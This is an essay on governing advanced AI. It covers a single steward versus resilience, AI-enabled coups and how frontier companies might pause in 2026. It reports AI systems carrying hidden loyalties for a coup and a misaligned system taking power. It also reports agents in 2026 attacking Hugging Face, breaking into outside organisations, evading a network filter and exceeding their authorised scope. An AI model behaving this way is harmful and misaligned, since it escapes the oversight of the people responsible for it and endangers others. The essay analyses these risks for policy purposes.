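AI can help people to govern AI only if it becomes useful for that well before it becomes dangerous. In *AI for AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith calls the period in between a "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to improve safety greatly but not yet capable enough to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He doubts that people can count on such a period, especially a long one. He also worries that people may fail to get an AI's best work or to judge it properly, and that an AI might sabotage safety work in particular.

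The period between AI becoming a reliable adviser to governments and becoming able to overpower humanity must be longer than institutions take to change. Suppose it lasts three years. If governments take two years to adopt such a tool, they will have one year to benefit from it, and if they take four, they will have none. AI's abilities also develop unevenly, so a system might be expert at hacking before it is any good at diplomacy.

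An agreement to hold AI below a certain level, such as the capability ceiling in the AI Futures Project's plan, would make the period longer. But countries would have to reach that agreement while AI could still do little to help them. A gradual start might get round this difficulty. Modest tools could help secure a short delay, which would allow time to develop better ones. Existing institutions would still have to take the first step.

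In a winning entry for the Future of Life Institute's AI worldbuilding contest, Jackson Wagner imagined a world that had enough time. In his scenario, China encourages its local governments to automate their paperwork in 2024. Some provinces go further and use AI models to set tax rates, or combine AI with prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. These methods work so well that other countries copy them and start competing to govern better. The US Congress stops passing laws directly and instead chooses a weighted index of goals such as life expectancy, social trust and national income. Traders bet on whether each proposed law would raise the index, and laws with good forecasts pass automatically if they respect certain basic limits.

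In 2038 American and Chinese military AIs respond to each other's manoeuvres by recommending ever more aggressive deployments. For about a day, until their leaders talk, each country believes the other is invading. Because governments have become much more competent by then, they recognise the wider danger, and in 2040 they agree to merge the leading AI projects into one international effort to solve alignment. They suppress advanced research elsewhere and control the supply of chips.

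In this story, AI improves government, and better government leads to alignment. The story depends on a frightening incident that happens to kill nobody, and on 14 years between the first provincial experiments and the crisis. It also gives great power to whoever writes the index, since a law could raise every item on it while harming something Congress forgot to include. The contest required a peaceful and prosperous future, and Wagner doubted that humanity would be so lucky. He thought that better governance might help a great deal by 2070 but not by 2030, and that people would have to solve alignment eventually anyway.

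### Whether the work ever ends

Wagner's governments cooperate to finish a task. Stephen Casper (2025), an AI safety researcher, thinks AI safety is instead a "neverending, unsexy struggle" to maintain institutions. He argues that if humanity survives the arrival of very powerful AI, either one coalition will control it or it will spread. He considers control by one coalition unlikely, since no country came to dominate the world in the 1940s, though nuclear weapons might have allowed it. If AI spreads, some of those who build it will almost inevitably be reckless or malicious.

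Alignment would then be enough only if the people in control were reliably responsible and no disaster could arise from many systems acting together. Casper compares this with nuclear engineering, where the technology already reliably does what its users intend, whether that is producing power or destroying cities, and the lasting danger comes from the institutions that control it. He also thinks it very unlikely that people following the best safety practices of their day would cause an AI catastrophe. He would therefore prioritize more capable governments, greater openness from companies, and preparation for disasters.

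Steven Byrnes, who works on alignment, replied that hardly anyone in his field thinks alignment is enough, but that advanced AI can't be safe without it. Casper answered that existing alignment methods were more likely than not already good enough. Byrnes strongly disagreed. He argued that humanity must either never build superintelligence or both invent adequate safety practices and get people to follow them. In his view, it makes no sense to neglect inventing those practices because people might not follow them. Inventing the strictest kind of containment for dangerous viruses wasn't a waste of time just because some laboratories study them with weak precautions. Much of Casper's case for changing priorities depends on his belief that existing methods are good enough. Someone who rejects that belief can accept everything he says about institutions and still want more alignment research.

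Another commenter objected to the word "neverending", arguing that powerful AI that people could control or align would transform the institutional problem, because most coordination failures come from a lack of intelligence. The commenter expected a difficult period of a few decades at most, after which people would have handed most decisions to much more capable successors. Casper answered that people can easily use this view to justify harmful actions. The commenter replied that greater intelligence could also solve these problems honestly, and that good decisions matter more than the survival of any particular institution.

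Greater intelligence would help where two sides want the same outcome but distrust each other. It would help less where they want incompatible things, since even a very clever negotiator can't give the same territory to both. The commenter has a stronger case for doubting that today's institutions will last forever, but they may have to last until people have an AI they can safely rely on. Casper and the commenter could therefore support the same inspectors and regulators for the next ten years, and disagree only about whether to set a date for disbanding them.

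## The case against having any single steward

People who distrust concentrated power ask who could disband AI's inspectors and regulators if they refused to go. A steward must be able to stop any company or government from building dangerous AI, and a body with that much power could probably also stop an election or a rebellion. Critics therefore think a steward may create a worse danger than it removes. They add that a single authority's mistakes would affect everyone, and that society may be able to cope with AI without a steward.

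### How AI removes a ruler's need for other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could end this dependence by letting a ruler replace all these people with systems loyal to one person. Between 1950 and 2010 more than 200 coups succeeded, some with only a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from intervening. Mature democracies have rarely had coups, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be too, but robots that replaced those soldiers would have whatever loyalties their makers gave them.

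A head of state could obtain such loyalty openly. Suppose an army, during a stand-off with a rival power, replaces soldiers with robots trained to obey both the law and the president. If nobody has decided which takes priority, the robots may follow an illegal order.

The head of an AI company could secretly gain military power by replacing the company's researchers with obedient AI systems and telling them to make the next generation of models loyal to one person. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually one of them would design weapons for the army. The army might find nothing when it tested them, since the company that hid the loyalty would also know most about how to look for it. A small group with sole access to the best AI might not need to supply the army at all. It could hack the army's existing robots, or build its own drones in an automated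 factory with no workers to raise the alarm.

None of this requires alignment to fail, since an aligned AI would be more useful to plotters than an unreliable one. If alignment had failed unnoticed, a coup could make things even worse. One reader of the *AI-enabled coups* paper pointed out that plotters would have to rely on their AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it, so a misaligned system could take power for itself.

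Forethought advises governments to avoid a single national AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks. It accepts that such a project might ease the race, allow more spending on safety and make models harder to steal. But nobody outside would know enough to check the project's models for hidden loyalties, and the whole government would depend on one supplier. The same objection applies to any steward that keeps the best AI for itself. Tom Davidson of Forethought puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10 per cent over 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, though this is a judgement because no such coup has ever happened.

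### Caplan on lasting totalitarianism

Tyrannies have often softened when power passed to new leaders. Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death, and China began to open its economy two years after Mao's. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), argued that a totalitarian state lasts only if it solves the problem of succession. To keep up with freer rivals, it has to expose its future leaders to the outside world, which weakens their faith in the system. He concluded that the main technological danger is anything that helps with succession. He saw movement towards world government as the main political danger, because it would remove the outside world that weakens future leaders' faith.

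A steward with advanced AI might provide both. A ruler's AI systems wouldn't grow old or lose faith, and they could pursue the ruler's aims long after the ruler died. The steward would also have removed any rival it had to keep up with. Its subjects couldn't leave either. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that people can't "vote with their feet" against a government that is everywhere.

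In a book chapter he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He warned those who want countries to unite against threats to humanity that "unification itself is the greater threat". But of all the catastrophes in the book, only nuclear war made him hesitate. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone could accept his estimate and still want a steward.

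Suppose a steward would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by three quarters. Suppose also that, if it succeeded, it would have a 10 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, which would be just as bad. If the risk without a steward is 40 per cent, having one lowers the total chance of disaster to 19 per cent. If the risk is 4 per cent, having one raises the total to about 11 per cent. This steward would be worth having only if the original risk were above about 13 per cent. Amodei, Musk and Häggström have all put the risk at 10 per cent or more, which doesn't settle whether it is above that threshold.

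*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, gives it somewhat lower priority than the most pressing risks because a lasting tyranny would need several unlikely steps. A regime would first have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. That is reassuring in today's world, but a working steward would already have much of the necessary control, and a would-be tyrant would only have to capture it.

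### One mistake for everyone

A well-meaning authority can also be wrong. In the late 1950s companies began selling the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe malformations in thousands of children whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. The drug harmed few children in the United States, where the regulator had not approved it. A single world regulator might have blocked the drug, but it might just as easily have approved it for every country.

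In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson calls global governance a "single point of failure". He grants that it could suppress wars between states and deal with global problems such as climate change. But he argues that as outside competition weakens, politicians become freer to fight over spoils, suppress dissent and entrench themselves.

Hanson also asks whether such a government would rot. Large software systems do, because each change makes more of their parts depend on one another, until replacing the whole system is easier than changing it. Laws become tangled similarly, and older firms grow more slowly. Industries usually keep improving because new firms replace old ones, though they innovate much less when a few firms dominate. Hanson leaves open which of these a world government would resemble, and wonders whether keeping it simple and modular would prevent the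 decay. A steward for AI could decay as software does. Its list of approved training methods might grow with every dispute, until nobody understood it well enough to remove anything.

Making the government more competent would not necessarily help. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson considers a world government that runs on futarchy, his name for choosing policies through betting markets. Congress does much the same in Jackson Wagner's hopeful scenario. Hanson thinks that if this world government aimed to preserve itself and please its residents, it might do both very well, prevent any rival from rising, and let humanity shrink comfortably towards extinction.

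The argument from error is strongest when a mistake harms only those who make it. Suppose ten countries decide separately about some technology, and each has a 20 per cent chance of making a ruinous mistake. If each mistake ruins only the country that makes it, the chance that all ten are ruined is about one in ten million, and the survivors can learn from the others. A single authority with the same error rate would have a 20 per cent chance of ruining everyone. But if one country's mistake would ruin the whole world, the chance that at least one of the ten makes it is 89 per cent, and the single authority is much safer.

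### Resilience instead of control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI needs a central controller. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommended addressing catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

Kapoor and Narayanan developed the case in a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that have not yet occurred, burdens companies instead of the people who misuse their products, and bypasses normal law-making. A steward that could halt AI by decree would do all three. Enforcing nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it worked as well as it did because bombs need enriched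 uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck in AI, and estimate that restrictions would delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most. Governments that wanted a longer delay would have to control which models people could publish, and would want similar powers over the next technology.

The American government once restricted the export of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it. After judges and officials rolled back the restrictions, encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Programs that find software flaws on a scale no person could match have also been freely available for years. They have helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders have fuller access to the systems they are testing. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help for hospitals, schools and power grids. Against biological attacks, they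 would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would also stop attackers who don't use AI.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has made a related argument since 2023 called d/acc, a play on "accelerationism" in which the d stands partly for defence. He wants people to speed up the development of technologies that make defending easier than attacking, such as air filters, faster vaccines and software that engineers can prove secure. If defence is easy enough, nobody needs an authority that watches every possible attacker.

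Here too, several modest defences can be strong in combination. If an attacker must get through five steps and defenders stop 60 per cent of attempts at each, only about 1 per cent of attacks succeed. Resilience also doesn't require any single body to pass all four tests, since a hospital can secure its own computers without governing anyone else's.

But somebody still has to fund and coordinate the defences, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is bad at this. In their 2026 essay, they also focus mainly on people who misuse AI and say little about an AI that escapes its developers' control. They assume AI will be a normal technology when they warn that drastic measures would make things worse, but someone who expects superintelligence can accept the warning without that assumption.

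### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom answered the faith in dispersed power by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. People can draw a ball but can't put it back, and they have not yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis, which *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* introduced to forum readers, is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".

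Both terms have definitions. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of Bostrom's article, quotes his threshold for devastation, which is a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Today 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion people. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
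- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where national security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make at home. If one person in a million wanted to use one, there would be about 8,000 such people. Stopping 99 per cent of them would be an excellent result against burglars, but here it would still leave 80 people with nuclear weapons. In other versions of the hypothesis, disaster could happen without a fanatic, because two governments each expect to win by striking first or because millions of people each do a little damage that adds up.

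The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) described how technology that let individuals kill millions would change the case for freedom. The Soviet bloc had little crime because everyone feared the state, but its poverty and oppression far outweighed that advantage. Free societies could tolerate more crime because a criminal might kill a few people, or in one extreme case thousands, and only a government could kill more. With that technology, the advantage of a police state would be much larger.

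### Whether advanced AI meets the conditions

Society has the features that Bostrom describes. No institution can reliably stop dangerous AI projects everywhere, and developers have all the usual motives. Causing harm with AI may take even less malice than with a home-made bomb, because a careless developer could lose control of a system without meaning to hurt anyone.

It is less clear that AI will put devastating power in many hands. Hanson's 2018 reply to Bostrom, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, reports a comparison of weapons by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small groups could do. Nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle and needed large support teams. A reader objected that thieves don't pay for development. This objection matters more for AI because a thief can run a stolen model on as many chips as they can get,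 whereas stealing a warhead yields only one.

For now, only governments and large companies can afford to train the most advanced AI. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. One estimate is that the computing needed for the same ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continues and the price of computing stays the same, matching that model would cost about $4 million after five years and $150,000 after eight. The situation would then resemble Bostrom's contest between powerful rivals at first, and his example of the home-made bomb within a decade.

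Kapoor and Narayanan believe that AI has no physical bottleneck, which supports arguments both for and against a single steward. If they are right, there is reason to doubt that a steward could keep dangerous models from spreading. But if those models can devastate civilisation, there is also reason to expect that many people will soon be able to do so.

Much then depends on whether defenders can use better AI to protect everyone. By the time a small group can afford a model that was once the best, governments and companies will have stronger ones. Defenders could use these to repair software before an attacker finds the flaws, but they might not be able to stop an engineered virus that is already spreading. Nobody has shown whether AI favours attackers enough to outweigh the defenders' better models.

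Even if Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, the remedy doesn't have to be a steward over everything. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that different dangerous technologies have different antidotes, and accuses Bostrom of prescribing global surveillance for all of them. A commenter defended Bostrom by quoting his qualification that the strength of the reason for surveillance and global governance is "roughly proportional to the probability" that the hypothesis is true. Bostrom also discussed the drawbacks of both. A body that could only shut down large clusters of AI chips would be much less of a threat than one that watched everybody, but it would also be less effective against a model that runs on a few chips.

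### Safeguards on a steward's power

Separation of powers mainly protects the test of trust. Forethought proposes that orders to large groups of military robots need several people's approval, that armies buy AI from several independent projects, and that courts and legislatures oversee any central project. Suppose officials decide independently, and each has a 10 per cent chance of approving an order to seize power and a 90 per cent chance of approving a necessary emergency order.

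| Approvals needed | Order to seize power succeeds | Necessary order succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **One official out of one** | 10% | 90% |
| **Three out of five** | 0.9% | 99% |
| **Five out of five** | 0.001% | 59% |

A majority rule improves both results, but a rule requiring unanimity makes the steward much worse at deciding. The benefit shrinks if one president appointed all five officials, or if they all take advice from the same AI. In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack the system that most officers consult and use it to tell those officers that a coup has already succeeded.

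Rose Hadshar, a co-author of the paper, also wants several branches of government to have the best AI systems, according to the summary of a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. This would also protect the test of understanding, because more people could find the steward's mistakes. But wider access might make the steward less able to bind others if dangerous capabilities leaked. Forethought would therefore share strategic advice widely, give hacking tools first to those securing critical systems, and keep weapons research overseen by several government bodies.

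Putting several countries in control protects trust between nations and makes it more likely that someone will question a mistake, but it slows decisions. Shared control also lasts only while the strongest member needs the others. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain consented to their use against Japan in 1945, and by 1948 it had given up its veto.

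An expiry date on a steward's power protects trust because the steward has to ask for that power again. The Roman republic limited its dictators to six months, which worked for centuries, until Sulla took the office without a time limit and Caesar later took it for life. An expiry date is more convincing if the power ends automatically unless other people renew it. But it also makes the steward less able to bind everyone, since rivals can wait for the power to lapse, as they can with a halt agreement that needs renewing.

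In 2025 Buterin suggested a scheme that would avoid part of this difficulty. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week. If the authority lapsed, AI would stop instead of advancing unchecked. Because the permission would cover every chip or none, the bodies could not shut down their enemies' chips while running their own. However, any one of them could demand concessions from the whole world by refusing to sign.

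Forethought also wants developers to train AI systems to obey the law, refuse to help with coups and report anyone who asks them to. This would restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers now provide. But an AI may not know which order is lawful when a president and a court disagree. It could also refuse lawful orders. If one order in 10,000 is part of an unlawful seizure of power, and an AI correctly judges 99 per cent of both lawful and unlawful orders, it would refuse about 100 lawful orders for each unlawful one. The safeguard would protect trust but weaken the steward's power to decide and enforce, and a government at war would be tempted to remove it.

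Anyone who can retrain the AI can train it to stop refusing, but if nobody can retrain it, nobody can correct its mistakes. As a partial solution, Forethought proposes having several people review every change and keeping digital fingerprints of the model in different places to reveal tampering. A determined ruler might still get around these measures. But Forethought expects many leaders to seize power only if they get an easy chance, and thinks they might accept such limits now, while none of them knows who will get that chance.

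## Whether AI companies can restrain themselves

No institution can yet stop dangerous AI development everywhere, so restraint depends mainly on the companies developing AI. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asks what prevents the companies' leaders from agreeing to stop. People usually cite arms races and game theory. She finds that explanation believable in the abstract, but less so when she considers who the leaders are.

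### What stops the leaders from agreeing

Grace notes that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge and imminent risk, yet all run companies that are building it. An ordinary person with that belief could do little about it, but these four are rich, powerful and clever, and one has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Grace thinks that if they talked and decided they wanted a mutual pause, they could probably get one by winning over the other people they needed and working out how to check and enforce the deal. She asks what would stop them from persuading China's leader, and whether they can't reach him, can't reason with him or have nothing he wants. She suspects that the four aren't trying as hard as they could.

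Her argument applies only if the leaders want a mutual pause. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* reports that Musk and Hassabis have said they would slow down if they could, and that Amodei has wished for more time. It calls their insistence that coordination could never happen "an awfully convenient belief". But people can want more time without wanting to stop, and in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely.

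The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei should say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Amodei would give up little by publicly saying yes, because he would be committed to nothing until the others agreed, and his rivals would learn that they were in a stag hunt with him, a situation in which each side does best by cooperating if the others do too. If he said no, it would mean that he is continuing to develop AI for reasons other than the race.

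Even leaders who wanted a pause would face obstacles. In the replies to *An easy coordination problem*, one reader argued that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis hold power that investors or a parent company may withdraw if progress stops. Musk owns more of what he controls, but he too needs capital from people who expect growth. Amodei became more exposed to investor pressure when Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. But on the morning he announced a delay to Anthropic's next model, its shares were up about 8 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The rise may not show that investors would accept a pause, because share prices move for many reasons and investors may have expected the delay to be short.

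The leaders also distrust one another. Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman and later fell out with him, so he may not want to make another deal with Altman. Another reader suggested that if Anthropic were nearly certain that a superintelligence built by xAI would be misaligned, it might race even if its own had a 50 per cent chance of being misaligned. The same reader imagined two companies that could either share the world's resources equally or race. In the race, each would have a 49 per cent chance of getting everything, and there would be a 2 per cent chance of destroying the world. If half the resources are worth half as much as all of them, sharing is slightly better. But a leader who cares a great deal about coming first might value half at only 40 per cent of the whole, and would then prefer to race.

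An agreement among the four would also leave out Meta and the Chinese developers. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months, which limits what the four could gain by pausing alone. An agreement between rivals to postpone their products also looks much like a cartel, which creates difficulties under competition law. Amodei has acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Each company can lawfully slow down by itself, but doing so would leave it most exposed to competitors.

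Finally, a company's staff can leave. A developer's value lies largely in a few thousand people whom any rival would hire, and they would take much of their knowledge with them.

### A board that could not overrule its company

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how much power they had. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit humanity, not to investors. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI about $13 billion, offered to hire him and anyone who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit. Many also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman had agreed to return, and most of the directors who had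 removed him left the board.

The directors always had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep him out because almost everyone whose work made OpenAI valuable was ready to do the same work elsewhere. The episode is a poor test of restraint, however, because the board did not say it was acting to stop a dangerous system and gave the staff very little explanation. Employees who rejected an unexplained dismissal might have accepted a pause if the board had shown them an alarming test result.

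At Anthropic, by contrast, a Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to choose a majority of the directors. A participant in a discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* quoted the view that the trust's influence would still be limited, because the directors it chose would in practice face much the same incentives as the rest of the board. That would make the board less likely to revolt suddenly, as OpenAI's did, but also less likely to ever stop the company.

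### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can also bind itself by publishing rules in advance. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more dangerous and to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Other leading developers then wrote similar policies.

Anthropic has since weakened these promises more than once. In 2023 it promised to define the fourth level of its safety scheme by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, after evaluators found that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy in force at the time described the abilities that would trigger the fourth level but lacked the detailed warning tests promised earlier. Anthropic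 replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for this change is that a developer that pauses alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. But the revised promise applies when Anthropic has little to lose by pausing and lapses when the race is close, which is also when developers are under most pressure to cut corners. It also gives rivals less assurance, because they would have to guess whether Anthropic considered its lead significant.

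### The pauses of 2026

Both companies nevertheless held back a good deal of work later that year. The table lists the main cases and the date each became public.

| Company and date | What it held back | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, 18 August** | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run of that kind | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, and concern about a coming model's hacking ability |
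| **Anthropic, 31 August** | Its riskier training environments and external cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the training environments | Its models had broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests |
| **OpenAI, by 25 September** | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident of further safeguards | An agent evaded a network filter on 20 September; some reports pointed instead to agents that had probed government websites |
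| **OpenAI, 28 September** | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| **Anthropic, 30 November** | The main training of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for training; releases until it can detect misuse better | No incident, according to Amodei |

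These pauses stopped different things. When a company postpones a release, the public is safer from that model, but the company's researchers can still use it to build the next one. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk drew this distinction in September, saying that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. If the main danger is AI that speeds up AI research, postponing a release does little to reduce it. Stopping training or limiting what a new model may do inside the company does more.

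Anthropic's November measures included a limit of that sort. The company must now wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days. If a company produces a new generation every 120 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 12 per cent, and probably less, because people and older models would keep working. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by up to 50 to 75 per cent. Anthropic's rule therefore mainly gives its staff time to examine a model before they rely on it.

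### Proposals to slow down together

One reader of Grace's post predicted in April that the leaders would agree to a pause only if they began to feel afraid. Altman showed some of that fear in July. He described the Hugging Face attack as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

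On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies also published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the American government to back international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development across the industry, including technical methods and forms of oversight. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, who reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stressed that the request was only to prepare for later coordination. Even so, the statement weakens the assumption that staff would desert any leader who slowed down. OpenAI's employees used their power to restore a chief executive in 2023, but by 2026 many employees across the industry were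 asking for the means to make a slowdown possible.

Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, though he did not want them to stop training. He thought earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared working on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in instructive ways, so he believes that an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

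1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify them.

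Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Musk and Hassabis also expressed support. All four leaders Grace had named now publicly favoured pacing, which is close to the situation she had asked about, but they still did not agree on a pause.

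Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but doesn't want him in charge of the remedy. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed rules for everyone. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position benefits the leader, so his support is weaker evidence of sacrifice than support from a third-place company would be. His motive doesn't make the proposal bad, because in a stag hunt every party to an agreement can expect to gain from it.

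On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord covers far more of the industry than any earlier private deal, and it includes Meta, whose chief executive doubted that a general slowdown was necessary. But it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as Trump conceded by calling it "morally binding". It deals with how companies check their own work and doesn't set a common pace for AI development.

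By the end of November, the two leading developers still disagreed about who should set limits on advanced AI. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Amodei, writing the same day, wanted limits to be set by law.

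OpenAI suggests measuring the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word of a text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures, and Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common standard. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist admits perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the improvement from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, so companies could endorse it without knowing whether it would slow them down.

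*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* attributes such gaps to companies underinvesting in shared arrangements, because the whole industry benefits from them but only some companies pay. The paper applies this mainly to plans for responding together when prevention fails, and recommends advance commitments, shared protocols and permanent places to meet.

### What the embedded evaluators can see

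OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Evaluators inside each company could help, because a developer that would pause only if its rivals did needs a way to see whether they have paused.

Anthropic began to keep its promise on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, received company computers, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They aren't allowed to see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can object publicly. Both Anthropic and OpenAI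 had earlier sought much more control over publication. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those at the lowest level need permission to publish.

METR takes no money from AI companies, but Anthropic still chose its own examiner. The team is also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Six people who must read a large company's internal reports while designing their own tests will leave many of those reports unread.

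In November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models almost twice as fast with help from AI. The finding was useful and not obviously flattering, which suggests that METR's evaluation has some independence. However, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz, who is friendlier to the idea, wrote in December that the companies were letting evaluators in but withholding some of the access they had promised, to protect their intellectual property. This seriously limits the use of evaluators to police a joint slowdown. To confirm that a company has slowed down, its rivals would want to know what it is training and how much computing power it is using, which are among the secrets it most wants to keep from them.

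OpenAI was further behind and had not yet presented its own plan for embedded evaluators in mid-October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. A check on one company gives its rivals some assurance without giving that company any assurance about them.

### Restraint that costs a company its lead

A pause after an incident is weak evidence that a company will put safety ahead of winning, because a purely selfish company might well pause too. If its agents have just broken into someone else's network, it has to find the fault, and it faces lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers if the same thing happens again. Stronger evidence would be a company that held back while its rivals gained on it, even though continuing posed no risk to its own interests.

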